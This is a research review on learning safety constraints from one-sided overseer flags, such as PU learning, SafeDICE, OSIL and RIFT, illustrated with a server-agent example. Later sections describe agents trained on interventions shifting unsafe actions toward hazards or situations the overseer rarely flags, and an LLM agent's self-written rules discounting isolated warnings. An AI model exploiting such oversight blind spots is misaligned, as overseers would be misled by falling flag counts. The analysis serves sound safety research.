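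If the engineer knows e(x), they can correct the risk with the weights that Bekker and colleagues propose. Each flagged action counts as 1/e unsafe actions and also as 1 − 1/e safe ones, a negative weight unless e = 1. Each silent action counts as one safe action. The 980 silent permission changes therefore add 980 to the safe total and the 20 flagged ones add −180, which gives the correct total of 800. Bekker and Davis note that some classifiers and software packages can't handle negative weights.

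When the engineer has only an estimate ê(x) of e(x), the learned probability becomes p(x) × e(x)/ê(x). Bekker and colleagues are more concerned about estimates that are too low, which make positives seem more common than they are. In a safety constraint, such estimates cause needless blocking, while estimates that are too high let hazards through. For example, if the engineer uses 0.4 for permission changes when the true value is 0.1, the learned probability is again 5%.

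Their method for estimating e(x), SAR-EM, fits it together with the classifier:

1. Train a first classifier as if silence meant safe. Use its output to make a first model of e(x).
2. Calculate the probability that each silent action was unsafe, using the formula p(1 − e)/(1 − pe) with the current models. Flagged actions get a probability of 1.
3. Retrain the classifier, counting each action partly as unsafe and partly as safe in proportion to that probability.
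4. Retrain the model of e(x) to predict flags, giving more weight to actions that are probably unsafe.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until both the overall fit and the model of e(x) stop changing.

SAR-EM needs the restriction described earlier, that flagging depends on only some of the features and the engineer knows which. Without it, any combination of p and e that produces the observed flag rates is a stopping point. If p and e for deletions start at 30% and 60%, for example, step 2 assigns 120 hazards to the silent deletions, and steps 3 and 4 return the same 30% and 60%. Starting values of 60% and 30% would also stay unchanged, so the result depends on the starting values.

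Bekker and colleagues tested SAR-EM on eight data sets with simulated labels. They added up to four artificial features that determined each positive example's chance of being labeled, between 20% and 80%, and specified these features in the algorithm's input. SAR-EM ranked examples significantly better than both the two methods that estimate α under SCAR and the method that treats unlabeled examples as negative. Treating unlabeled examples as negative sometimes worked better than the two SCAR methods. The researchers explain that a SCAR method is designed to classify the right number of examples as positive, so choosing the wrong ones produces both missed positives and false alarms.

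The mean squared error of the estimated e(x) was below 0.1 on all but one data set, and often close to zero. A mean squared error of 0.1 means the estimate is typically off by about 0.3, enough to mistake the 10% flagging probability of permission changes for 40%.

*PUe* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applies similar weights to the unbiased risk and to nnPU, but scales them to add up to 1. In the server example, the flagged permission changes would make up 40% of the total weight, which matches their share of the hazards. If every estimate of e(x) is too low by the same factor, the scaling cancels the error. The user still has to supply α, so the scaling does not reduce an error in α′.

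To estimate e(x), PUe trains a network to tell labeled examples from unlabeled ones, with a penalty that keeps the sum of its outputs close to the number of labels. If well calibrated, the network learns the chance that an action gets a flag, e(x)p(x), which equals e(x) only where p = 1, as is nearly true of clear pictures of digits. For a server log that records only the type of action, the network would output 18% and 2% instead of 60% and 10%, and the weighted flags would imply that 25% of each type is unsafe. An agent using these estimates would still forbid both types. But a single flag on one of the other 8,000 actions would be weighted to represent all 8,000, which would lower the estimate for every type to 5%, and the agent would permit everything.

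The PUe experiments show how much the weights can recover on images. In one test, the task was to recognize vehicles in photographs, with four kinds of vehicle as positives. The researchers compared Dist-PU, an existing method, with a version that used PUe's weights:

| Share of labels given to each kind of vehicle | Vehicles found, Dist-PU | Vehicles found with PUe |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 89.8% | 90.8% |
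| 72%, 15%, 10%, 3% | 80.0% | 86.5% |
| 8%, 86%, 2%, 4% | 79.3% | 81.7% |

PUe recovered about two-thirds of the loss in the second row but much less in the third. The researchers found that it helps less when the imbalance is extreme, because some kinds have too few labels and their estimated e(x) falls close to zero. On brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, where the true e(x) was unknown, PUe raised the accuracy of nnPU and Dist-PU by less than one percentage point.

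The correction can also lower accuracy when flagging is random. In the 2025 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which labeled positives at random, PUe classified 77.9% of test photographs correctly on one task, compared with 82.0% for plain nnPU. The earlier PUe experiments showed no such loss with evenly distributed labels.

### Why validation on the same log hides the error

Engineers normally check a classifier on data held back from training. If these data come from the same log, they are missing flags in the same way. This can distort estimates of recall, the share of hazards that the classifier forbids. Under SCAR, the flagged actions are a fair sample of the hazards, so the share of held-back flagged actions that the classifier forbids is a good estimate of recall. With selective flagging, this estimate weights each kind of hazard by how often the overseer flags it.

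A classifier that forbids only deletions catches 300 of the 500 hazards, so its recall is 60%. But it catches 180 of the 200 flagged hazards, so an estimate based only on flagged hazards would put its recall at 90%. If the overseer never flagged permission changes, that estimate would be 100%.

Precision, the share of forbidden actions that are really unsafe, is harder to estimate because nobody has labeled the silent actions. The most common tuning score for PU data, according to Bekker and Davis, doesn't require an estimate of precision. It is the square of recall divided by the share of all actions that the classifier forbids. The table compares two classifiers on this score, on recall and on total cost, counting a hazard as 9 and a needless block as 1. The estimated cost uses the unbiased risk with the correct α.

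| Measure | Forbid deletions: true value | Forbid deletions: estimate from flags | Forbid both types: true value | Forbid both types: estimate from flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 60% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Tuning score | 3.6 | 8.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Total cost | 2,500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |

Forbidding both types is better on all three measures, but the estimated tuning score and cost both favor forbidding only deletions. An engineer who trained both classifiers and compared them on held-back data would therefore choose the one that forbids only deletions, expecting it to permit 50 hazards when it actually permits 200. The estimates for the better classifier are exactly right, so checking only that classifier would not reveal the fault.

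Splitting the log differently or holding back more of it doesn't change these numbers. Weighting the held-back flags by 1/e(x) would correct them, but if the engineer uses the same wrong estimate ê(x) for training and validation, the training and validation results will match despite the error.

### Choosing a model without labeled safe actions

Wang and colleagues point out in their 2025 benchmark that many PU papers choose settings, or decide when to stop training, with a validation set that includes labeled negatives. This avoids the difficulty, but a safety engineer doesn't have such labels, and one who did could use them for ordinary supervised training.

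The benchmark compares this practice with two criteria that need only labeled positives and unlabeled examples. For a single log, the first criterion, proxy accuracy, is

2α × (share of flagged actions forbidden) + (share of all actions permitted).

Under SCAR, the first measure's expected value is the true accuracy plus α, so it puts classifiers in the right order. The second, proxy AUC, is the chance that a random flagged action scores higher than a random unflagged one. It also orders classifiers correctly under SCAR and doesn't require α, but it measures only how well a classifier ranks actions, not where it sets the cutoff between permitted and forbidden ones.

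On one set of photographs, the choice of criterion made little difference for some methods and a great deal for others:

| Method | Accuracy, chosen by proxy accuracy | Accuracy, chosen by proxy AUC | Accuracy, chosen with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| nnPU, adjusted for a single log | 85.5% | 86.0% | 86.4% |
| VPU | 84.9% | 65.7% | 85.8% |
| Holistic-PU | 50.2% | 50.0% | 81.8% |

Without true labels, Holistic-PU did no better than calling every image positive. VPU ranked images well when Wang and colleagues chose the model by proxy AUC, but its cutoff for calling an image positive was wrong. No algorithm was best on every data set and measure, and some early, simple ones did well. The researchers recommend matching the selection criterion to the measure that matters in use.

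Accuracy is the wrong measure for rare hazards, even if the engineer can calculate it exactly. In the running example, permitting everything is 95% accurate, while forbidding both dangerous types is 85% accurate. It would be better to select a classifier by estimated cost, but that estimate still depends on SCAR or on a good estimate of e(x).

*PU-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 methods on eight data sets, with 2,880 evaluations, and varies the share of positives that are labeled and the bias in choosing them. According to Papernotes' *PU-Bench*, a secondhand summary, every method got worse under selective labeling. Methods designed for biased labels held up better when only 5% of positives were labeled, but at 50% some SCAR methods could beat them. The old nnPU method remained competitive with newer ones.

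According to the summary, the benchmark also treats α as known and keeps the version of each model with the best macro-F1 on validation data. Macro-F1 averages a score for each class, so calculating it normally requires labeled negatives. If the benchmark used them, its results show how well these methods can do with labels that the server company doesn't have. To get such labels, the company would have to find out whether some of its silent actions were safe.

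## Constraint-learning systems trained on one-sided labels

Researchers have built several systems, mostly for simulated robots, that learn constraints from labeled examples of only one class. Some learn from unsafe behavior, like the flagged actions in the running example, and others from safe behavior, usually demonstrated by an expert. The labels often apply to a whole trajectory, meaning the sequence of states and actions in one run, so the system also has to work out which steps made the run unsafe.

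### SafeDICE: subtracting the unsafe runs

In *SafeDICE*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) train an agent on a few runs labeled unsafe and a large unlabeled set that mixes safe and unsafe runs. The unsafe runs, which they call "non-preferred", earn a high reward but exceed a limit on cost, the simulator's measure of harm. The agent learns only from these recorded runs and can't try out actions itself.

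Let d_U be how often each combination of state and action occurs in the unlabeled runs, d_N the same for unsafe runs and d_P for safe ones. If a share α of the unlabeled data is unsafe, then

d_U = (1 − α)d_P + αd_N, so d_P = (d_U − αd_N)/(1 − α).

The agent should imitate d_P. The equation uses the same d_N for labeled and unlabeled unsafe runs, which is the SCAR assumption. Training has five steps:

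1. Train a classifier to tell labeled steps from unlabeled ones. Its output gives the ratio d_N/d_U for each step.
2. Set α to the smallest value of d_U/d_N in the unlabeled data, which is the largest unsafe share that fits.
3. Give each step a reward that falls as d_N/d_U rises.
4. Weight each unlabeled step by its own reward and by the rewards that tend to follow it, so that a harmless-looking step counts for less if it leads toward behavior typical of unsafe runs.
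5. Train the policy to copy the unlabeled steps in proportion to their weights.

The label on a run therefore affects how each step is judged through how often that step occurs in flagged and unflagged runs. If a server agent reads files equally often in both, reading files gets no blame. Deleting the only copy of a file is blamed if it is more common in the flagged runs.

The choice of α is exactly right if some step occurs in unsafe runs and never in safe ones. Otherwise, the paper bounds the error in d_P by ε/(1 + ε), where ε is the smallest ratio of d_P to d_N. (A sign slip in the proof makes this slightly too small. The correct bound is ε, which is nearly the same when ε is small.)

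Jang and colleagues tested SafeDICE on five simulated robot tasks, with 10 to 80 labeled runs and 2,000 to 5,000 unlabeled ones. The table gives the share of runs that broke the cost limit. DWBC, the best of the four baselines on every task, uses a PU classifier to select which steps to copy. COptiDICE is a reference method that is given the true costs and rewards.

| Task | Copying all unlabeled runs | DWBC | SafeDICE | COptiDICE |
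|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 48% | 47% | 34% | 6% |
| Walker | 22% | 11% | 0% | 1% |
| Quadruped | 38% | 34% | 24% | 16% |
| Goal | 38% | 31% | 21% | 32% |
| Button | 49% | 47% | 30% | 58% |

SafeDICE had the fewest violations of the methods trained without costs, even though DWBC's results came from the best of eight settings for each task. SafeDICE kept nearly all of the reward except on the Button task, where the safe runs it was meant to imitate also earned much less.

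These results hold only for labels that are a fair sample. The labeled runs came from the same unsafe policy that produced the unsafe part of the unlabeled data, so SCAR was true by construction. The running example shows what could happen otherwise. If we ignore the order of actions, deletions are 90% of the flagged actions and 8.4% of the silent ones, so SafeDICE would set α to 0.084/0.9 = 9.3%. It would then subtract 911 actions from the 9,800 silent ones: all 820 deletions and 91 permission changes. Permission changes would still be 10% of the remaining actions (889 of 8,889). The agent would stop deleting files but make permission changes as often as before, and 18.4% of them would be unsafe.

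This happens because SafeDICE makes an action rarer only if the action makes up a larger share of the labeled data than of the unlabeled data. If the overseer had never flagged a permission change, the agent would make permission changes about 9% more often, because they would take up part of the share that deletions lost.

One small experiment did use unrepresentative labels. In a gridworld with two unsafe routes, the labeled and unlabeled unsafe runs contained the routes in different proportions. Jang and colleagues report that SafeDICE avoided both routes completely, while the baselines either took an unsafe route or failed to recover the safe one. The paper shows these results only as pictures. The subtraction formula predicts a worse result for SafeDICE, because it leaves some of the under-labeled route in place, so the proportions may not have differed much.

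### SafeMIL: comparing groups of runs

Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025), in *SafeMIL*, use multiple-instance learning, in which a label applies to a group of examples, called a bag, and not to each example in it. Their system learns a cost between 0 and 1 for every step, without anyone labeling a step:

1. Draw one bag of 128 short segments from the labeled unsafe runs and another from the unlabeled runs.
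2. Add up the predicted costs of the steps in each segment, and average the totals over each bag.
3. Adjust the cost model so that the labeled bag is more likely to have the higher average.
4. Train the policy to copy unlabeled runs, giving exponentially less weight to runs with higher predicted costs.

Grouping unlabeled runs into bags helps because a single unlabeled run may be as unsafe as a labeled one. If a share q of the unlabeled runs is safe, a bag of K runs includes at least one safe run with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ. When half are safe, this probability is 50% for a bag of one and 99.6% for a bag of eight.

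As in SafeDICE, the model treats steps that are more common in labeled runs as unsafe, including any harmless step that always comes with a hazard. For example, if the server agent always lists a folder before wiping it and seldom lists folders otherwise, the model can't distinguish the dangerous step from the harmless one.

The method doesn't need a value for α. It requires labeled runs to have a higher average cost than unlabeled ones, and its guarantee assumes that all unsafe runs have similar costs. This is weaker than SCAR, but it doesn't protect against a kind of hazard missing from the labels, because deletions alone can give the labeled runs the higher average cost.

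The test data came from a public collection of robot runs. Among runs with more than half the maximum reward, the researchers counted the quarter with the highest costs as unsafe and the quarter with the lowest as safe, and left out the rest. They labeled 50 unsafe runs and used a mix of safe and unsafe runs for an unlabeled set of 200. They do not state how they chose the 50, and they did not vary the choice in any experiment.

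The table shows average cost per run minus that of COptiDICE, so lower is better. T-REX-WBC learns to prefer unlabeled runs to labeled ones.

| Task | Copying all unlabeled runs | SafeDICE | T-REX-WBC | SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 14.7 | 6.9 | 9.3 | 1.2 |
| Swimmer | 89.8 | 142.6 | 60.4 | 10.2 |
| Ant | 38.5 | 41.0 | 25.7 | 0.9 |
| Circle | 83.4 | 65.4 | 4.8 | 39.2 |
| Goal | 10.3 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 5.6 |
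| Button | −10.7 | −11.1 | −15.1 | −10.3 |

SafeMIL was clearly safest on the three tasks with a speed limit, and also did best on Goal. On Circle, however, T-REX-WBC's excess cost was about an eighth of SafeMIL's. The paper's headline figure, a median improvement of 3.7 times over the best baseline, includes the weaker results but doesn't show how much the results vary.

### OSIL: runs with every level of cost

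Real runs seldom divide into very safe and very unsafe ones, so *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) restores the runs in between, using every high-reward run in the collection whatever its cost. The cost model again learns to score labeled runs above unlabeled ones, this time by comparing pairs of short segments. A second training objective gives steps from the same segment similar internal representations, which helps spread a label to neighboring steps.

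SafeMIL can use its learned costs only to choose which recorded runs to copy, whereas OSIL uses them to estimate the long-run cost of each action. OSIL then trains the policy to copy the data while keeping that cost low, so the policy can depart from recorded actions that look dangerous.

OSIL beat the best baseline on safety by a factor of nearly 2.8, averaged over the same six tasks, though the baselines did not include SafeMIL. On most tasks, SafeDICE did about as well as copying everything, which Burnwal and colleagues attribute to its assumption that every run is either low-cost or high-cost. That assumption can't be the whole explanation, because SafeDICE also improved little on plain copying in four of the six SafeMIL tasks, where the data had only those two kinds of run.

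The extended version of the paper, *OSIL* (2026), reports that the researchers labeled 50 runs drawn at random from the 30% with the highest costs. Runs with milder violations had no chance of being labeled, which makes this a simple case of obvious hazards drawing the most flags. The researchers used the same cutoff throughout, so the results don't show how much the cutoff matters.

On the Circle task, OSIL's safety declined gradually as the number of labeled runs fell from 50 to 5, and also as random runs replaced up to half of the labeled ones. OSIL still beat the baselines when 20% were replaced.

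No algorithm learned a safer policy on either of the two tasks tested when the labeled set included runs with low rewards as well as runs with high costs. The researchers explain that a robot can earn little reward in many ways, such as standing still or circling, so 50 labels did not cover the dangerous behavior well enough. They consider such labels outside the method's intended setting, but they may be common in practice. In the Q-OIL study, people supervising a robot arm tended to step in when progress stalled, and their interventions would produce a similar labeled set.

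### Safe Skill Planning: labels from the simulator

Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning*, also label unsafe behavior, although they call their data demonstrations. The simulator records a violation and ends the run when a robot falls over or its head hits the ground. Their system, Safe Skill Planning, labels a decision unsafe if a violation follows within the next 10 steps. It leaves all other decisions unlabeled, because some may bring the robot closer to a later fall.

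At each decision, the agent selects a "skill", a sequence of 10 actions that a neural network has compressed into 10 numbers. A risk predictor, trained with the nnPU loss, estimates the chance that a skill will lead to a violation from the current state. The agent samples 512 skills, keeps the 64 with the lowest predicted risk, and samples again from a distribution fitted to those 64. After six rounds, it carries out one of the resulting skills. It keeps updating the predictor as it trains in the simulator.

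Zhang and Guo compared the system with three others on four robots, over a million steps each. Their measure divides the reward per step by the total number of violations:

| Robot | Safe Skill Planning | Recovery RL | SMBPO | CPQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 23.5 | 13.1 | 28.7 | 11.8 |
| Cheetah | 173.7 | 146.3 | 147.0 | 92.3 |
| Hopper | 8.9 | 7.1 | 5.7 | 6.2 |
| Humanoid | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.38 |

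The averages come from only three runs, and the lead on Humanoid is negligible. Removing the risk predictor made performance substantially worse on the two robots tested without it. The researchers didn't compare the nnPU loss with an ordinary classifier that treats unlabeled decisions as safe, so the results support predicting risk but don't show that PU learning helps.

The nnPU loss assumes SCAR, which is doubtful here. A decision that makes a fall inevitable gets a label if the fall comes 10 steps later but not if it comes 15 steps later. The labeled decisions therefore overrepresent the last moments before a fall, when the danger is easiest to see. The paper doesn't test how this affects the predictor.

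### Learning from safe demonstrations

PU learning entered robot learning with good behavior, rather than unsafe behavior, as the labeled class. In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (2021), Xu and Denil applied it to adversarial imitation, where a classifier learns to tell an expert's behavior from the agent's and the agent earns reward when the classifier mistakes its behavior for the expert's. An ordinary classifier counts everything the agent does as bad, even after the agent has learned to act well. Xu and Denil avoided this by treating the agent's behavior as unlabeled. Their method learns a reward function rather than a constraint, but Zhang and Guo adopted a setting of its loss for their risk predictor.

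Peng and Billard (2024), in *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, also learn constraints from data in which only safe states are labeled. They assume that the expert maximizes a known reward without ever entering a forbidden state. If the agent finds a run that earns more reward than the expert's, it has probably entered a forbidden state, but the step at which it did so is unknown. They therefore label the expert's states safe and leave the states in the agent's high-reward runs unlabeled.

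The method repeats these steps:

1. Train the policy to earn reward while avoiding the states currently classified as forbidden.
2. Collect runs from it and keep those that earn more than the expert.
3. Train a classifier to tell the expert's states from the states in those runs.
4. Forbid states whose score is below half the label frequency, here the share of safe states that carry a label.
5. Save the states that look most clearly forbidden, and include them in later training.

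The saved states are the "memory replay" of the title. Without them, the policy learns to avoid a forbidden area and stops producing data there, and the classifier may then stop classifying the area as forbidden.

The fourth step is Elkan and Noto's correction, so it requires SCAR. Here SCAR means that the expert and the agent visit each place within the safe area in the same proportions. The researchers set the threshold by hand, at 0.2 or 0.3 depending on the task. With 6 to 45 demonstrations per task, the method found more accurate constraints and caused fewer violations than a maximum-entropy method, MECL, on two tasks with a point robot. The two methods performed similarly on a third task, where a simulated ant had to stay clear of a wall. None of the tests deliberately violated SCAR.

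Peng and Billard (2024) call SCAR potentially unrealistic in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*. Their two-step method, PUCL, instead picks "reliable" forbidden examples by distance, taking the states in the agent's high-reward runs that lie beyond a threshold distance from the nearest demonstrated states. Because experts sometimes pass close to a real boundary, the method also adds the state from each run that lies nearest to the reliable set.

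PUCL assumes that distance from the demonstrations indicates danger, so it doesn't require the expert and the agent to visit safe places equally often. The researchers say that choosing the threshold can be "tricky" and that results depend strongly on it. For an 18-dimensional robot, they set it by guessing that about 80% of the states an unconstrained policy visited were forbidden.

When an arm had to infer a speed limit from 30 demonstrations, the policy trained with PUCL broke the limit on 3.5% of steps, compared with 28.1% for MECL. In a task where an arm reached around tall cylinders, the researchers tried two ways of controlling the arm:

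| Measure | Reinforcement learning | Direct control of velocity |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden space that PUCL identified | 94.2% | 99.9% |
| Space marked forbidden that really was | 47.6% | 42.1% |
| Steps that broke the true constraint | 0.47% | 0.15% |

The arm was very safe, but more than half of the space that PUCL ruled out was harmless. This matters little if the arm has a free path around that space, but it would matter more for a server agent that needed an action it had wrongly learned to avoid.

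### Which mistake each approach makes by default

When labels mark unsafe behavior, a hazard missing from the labels looks like ordinary behavior and the agent may copy it. *OSIL* acknowledges this, warning that if important kinds of bad behavior are missing, "the agent may fail to learn to avoid them." When labels mark safe behavior, the usual mistake is to forbid safe actions that the agent tries but the expert didn't demonstrate. (The direction of the labels also affects what happens in states absent from both sets of data.)

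In the running example, suppose administrators demonstrated safe server work but never changed a permission. A system like PUCL that treated permission changes as far from everything demonstrated would forbid all 1,000 of them, stopping 200 hazards but also blocking 800 safe changes. SafeDICE, trained on the overseer's flags, would leave permission changes as common as before. With the penalties used earlier, forbidding them all results in a lower total penalty than leaving them alone, but the total would be higher if permission changes were rarely unsafe.

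Even safe demonstrations can lead to a safe set that is too large. If the log doesn't record backups, deleting the only copy of a file looks the same as a demonstrated deletion of a backed-up file, and PUCL would permit both. Both of Peng and Billard's methods also look for hazards only in runs that earn a high reward. They would probably miss a dangerous action that doesn't help the agent with its task, because the agent would have little reason to try it during training. They also assume that every demonstration is safe. If the administrators had made unsafe permission changes without noticing, the agent would learn that those changes were allowed.

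Among these studies, only SafeDICE varied how often different kinds of hazard were labeled, in a gridworld test for which it reported no numbers. None of the studies left one kind of hazard entirely unlabeled and counted how often the agent caused it. Such a test would be easy to run because the simulators record the true costs. In the Goal and Button tasks, for example, a robot incurs costs for entering marked danger zones and for touching obstacles. Researchers could label only the runs in which the robot entered a zone, then count how often the trained robot hit an obstacle.

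## What goes wrong when an agent acts on the learned constraint

A mistaken constraint does more damage once an agent acts on it, because training can move the agent toward hazards that the constraint permits. The agent's actions also determine what the overseer sees next, and they may lead to states that the original log doesn't cover.

### Training an agent to avoid flags

An engineer can skip the classifier and use flags directly as a penalty. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives a robot a reward of −1 for the step just before a person intervenes and 0 for every other step. The robot needs no other reward. It can become better at the task than the person supervising it, because spotting a mistake is often easier than correcting it.

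The method depends on when the person intervenes. In simulation, the researchers compared an overseer who usually intervened when the robot's action was clearly worse than the overseer's own with one who intervened at random. A score of 100 is the level of a reference expert:

| Task | Overseer's own score | Robot's score, interventions follow bad actions | Robot's score, random interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
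| Turning a pen | about 10 | 64 | 28 |
| Walking | about 20 | 103 | 19 |
| Walking | about 110 | 109 | 107 |
| Hopping | about 15 | 108 | 75 |

The timing of corrections mattered most when the overseer was bad at the task. A skilled overseer's corrections probably gave the robot good examples whenever they came. With a real person supervising, a robot arm inserted a peg in every test after six rounds of training, which took about 20 minutes.

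The overseer's tolerance also limits the result. Suppose the overseer allows any action that is at most δ worse than their own. In the bound that Luo and colleagues prove, the tolerated errors can add up to δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor that sets how much later steps count. At γ = 0.99, that is 100 times δ.

Teegavarapu and colleagues use interventions differently, adding a bonus to the person's corrective actions so that the robot explores similar ones. They have to stop the bonus from spreading back to earlier steps, because otherwise the robot would learn to make the mistakes that lead a person to correct it.

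### Many policies draw no flags

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, work out how much an agent's behavior can still vary once it avoids interventions. They describe a policy by the share of time it spends on each combination of state and action, with later steps counting less:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The state-action distributions d(s, a) that policies can achieve form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape in many dimensions. If φ(s, a) is the chance of an intervention, a policy's intervention rate is the sum of d(s, a) × φ(s, a) over all states and actions. This sum is linear in d, so the distributions with the lowest rate form a face of the polytope, which may be a corner, an edge or a larger flat region.

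In a simplified version of the running example, the server agent chooses only among deletions, permission changes and everything else, and its choices don't affect later states. Each policy is then a point in a triangle, and at each corner the agent does only one type of action. The flag rates are 18%, 2% and 0% respectively, so the policy with the fewest flags is the corner where the agent does only "everything else". Moving there would stop all 500 hazards but also 1,500 safe actions.

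If the overseer never flagged permission changes, the face would be the whole edge between permission changes and everything else, and the overseer would flag nothing along it. The agent would take no unsafe actions at the end with no permission changes. At the other end, all 10,000 of its actions would be permission changes, and 2,000 of those would be unsafe.

The size of the face depends on how informative the interventions are. The face is a single point if the overseer steps in whenever the agent departs from the best policy. If the overseer steps in only for one bad action in one state, the face contains nearly every policy that avoids that action. Pronovost and colleagues measure the face's size by the largest difference in true reward between two policies on it.

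The problem occurred in a simulated lunar lander task. The overseer intervenes if the lander descends too fast near the ground, so an agent can avoid interventions either by landing gently or by never approaching the ground. Agents trained with RLIF learned to stay away from the ground, which eliminated the interventions but left the task undone.

An action that never draws an intervention can also lead to a state where an intervention is unavoidable. If the lander cut its engine at high altitude, this overseer wouldn't react, but the lander might later be unable to slow down in time. A server agent might fill a disk with harmless files until it could continue only by deleting something that has no backup. A classifier that scores each action by its own flag rate would permit every step up to the last. Reinforcement learning can attribute the later flag to the earlier steps, but only if the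 overseer flags the eventual hazard.

### How RIFT chooses among them

An agent needs some other basis for choosing a policy on the face. Pronovost and colleagues show that RLIF, as implemented with a small bonus for randomness, tends toward the most random policy there. Their own method, residual intervention fine-tuning (RIFT), starts from a prior policy π₀, which might come from copying demonstrations, and maximizes the discounted sum of

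−φ(s, a) − ω × KL(π(s) ‖ π₀(s)).

The KL divergence measures how far the new policy π departs from the prior policy in a given state, and ω sets the weight on that divergence. When ω is very small, the result is whichever policy on the face is closest to the prior.

In the triangle, if the overseer never flags permission changes, the most random policy makes 5,000 of them, of which 1,000 are unsafe. With the agent's old behavior as the prior, RIFT drops the deletions and keeps the other actions in their old proportions. It makes about 1,111 permission changes, 222 of them unsafe. This is much safer than the most random policy, but slightly worse than the agent's old behavior, which included 200 unsafe permission changes. The paper proves that RIFT never raises the intervention rate above the prior's, but this guarantee doesn't cover unsafe actions that the overseer fails to flag.

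The table shows how often each method landed the simulated lander successfully:

| Simulated overseer | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 66% | 99% |
| Misses 80% of the steps that call for intervention | 31% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of those steps | 20% | 95% |
| Reacts 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Wrongly stops 80% of good runs | 47% | 92% |
| Wrongly stops 99% of good runs | 59% | 61% |

RIFT's tolerance of missed interventions is less reassuring than it looks because the simulated overseer missed at random, with the same probability at every bad step, as SCAR assumes. Random misses shrink the average penalty for every bad action by the same factor, so the agent still learns which actions are worse. Long mistakes also give the overseer many chances to intervene. If a bad descent lasts 100 steps, an overseer who misses 99% of them still intervenes at least once in 63% of such descents.

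Another of the paper's experiments comes closer to an overseer with a blind spot, because the overseer intervened only when the lander strayed sideways. RIFT still landed in most runs, but its failures were crashes into the ground, which these interventions never penalized. Any ability to land gently had to come from the prior policy. To check how much the prior contributes, the researchers built one from the intervention signal alone. It succeeded nearly half the time, and RIFT did not meaningfully improve it.

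The overseers in these experiments were all simulated. By default, they reacted to how bad the current action was, whereas people in the Q-OIL study reacted more to stalled progress. This difference can change which method looks best. When Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six learning algorithms, a simulated overseer that reacted to stalled progress produced the same ranking as real people, while one that reacted to the current action produced a less similar ranking.

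Ending a run after an emergency stop can also distort training. Pronovost and colleagues found that if the algorithm treats the stop as the true end of the task, the agent learns to avoid interventions even when they carry no penalty, because each one cuts off all later reward. The success rate collapsed in their test. They instead train the agent as though the run could have continued.

### What a falling flag count means

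In the RLIF experiments, interventions became rarer as the robot got better at turning the pen. That is what an engineer hopes a falling flag count means. It was true there because the simulated overseer compared every action with a good reference and rarely missed a large error. With a less even overseer, the same fall has other explanations. In the running example, flags could drop from 200 to 50 in at least three ways:

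| What changed | Unsafe deletions | Unsafe permission changes | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 300 | 200 | 200 |
| The agent takes a quarter as many unsafe actions of each type | 75 | 50 | 50 |
| The agent replaces every unsafe deletion with an unsafe permission change | 0 | 500 | 50 |
| The overseer becomes a quarter as likely to flag each hazard | 300 | 200 | 50 |

The engineer can detect the replacement by counting flags and actions by type, because all 50 flags would fall on permission changes and the agent would make 300 more of those changes. Under both of the other explanations, 45 flags would fall on deletions and 5 on permission changes, so the flag counts can't distinguish between them. The number of deletions can't either, since the agent may have made its deletions safe by backing up the files first.

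The agent could also shift unsafe actions of a single type to situations where the overseer flags fewer of them. Suppose again that the overseer flags 90% of unsafe deletions after the task has stalled and 30% when it is going smoothly. If the agent made all 300 unsafe deletions while the task was going smoothly, flags on deletions would halve from 180 to 90 with no gain in safety. An engineer whose log didn't record the task's progress would see only the drop in flags.

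Ordinary reward maximization can cause such a shift, even if the agent has no plan to deceive the overseer. Suppose an unsafe shortcut earns the agent 2 points and each flag subtracts 10. The expected penalty is 6 for an unsafe deletion and 1 for an unsafe permission change, so the agent scores higher if it stops the unsafe deletions and keeps making the unsafe permission changes. To deter those changes, the penalty would have to be more than 20 per flag. If the overseer never flags a kind of hazard, no penalty per flag can deter it.

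### Rules written from one-bit warnings

In Gallego's method, EPO-Safe, a language model reviews the warnings it has received and writes rules for itself. Besides the five grid puzzles, Gallego tested it with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on five text versions of similar problems, such as migrating a database.

By the third round of attempts, the typical run was free of warnings in all ten tasks with Claude and in nearly all of them with Gemini. The rules could be quite precise. In a puzzle with a movable box, the model learned that pushing the box from the north was dangerous and pushing it from the west was safe.

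Such rules describe safe actions as well as dangerous ones. During the review, the model must identify which attempts had no warnings and how they differed from the others, which encourages it to treat a lack of warnings as evidence of safety. That inference was sound in these tests because every dangerous step produced a warning. An agent supervised like the one in the running example might record that permission changes are safe, and would then follow that rule in later attempts.

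Filtering out false warnings can also hide hazards that the overseer already tends to miss. In the tests with false warnings, the model coped partly by learning to disregard isolated warnings. One of its rules counted an action as dangerous only if it drew a warning in at least two attempts. Gallego didn't vary missed warnings, but the rule's effect can be calculated. If an overseer flags a hazard 60% of the time and the agent repeats it in three attempts, the hazard draws at least two flags 65% of the time. At a flagging probability of 10%, that falls to 3%.

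Gallego also ran comparison agents that reviewed their attempts in the same way but were told "No safety warnings" every time, even after dangerous steps, so the flagging probability was zero for every hazard. In a boat-racing puzzle, Claude first went around the track in the safe direction. In one run, its dangerous steps then rose from 0 to 30 to 45, out of a possible 60, over three rounds. At least one of the three runs with each model stayed safe.

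The boat race is the only task in which agents clearly started safe and then became less safe. In the box puzzle, the agents were unsafe from the first round, before they had reviewed anything. In the whisky puzzle and the document-review task, the same kind of agent ended up safe because safe behavior also earned a higher visible reward.

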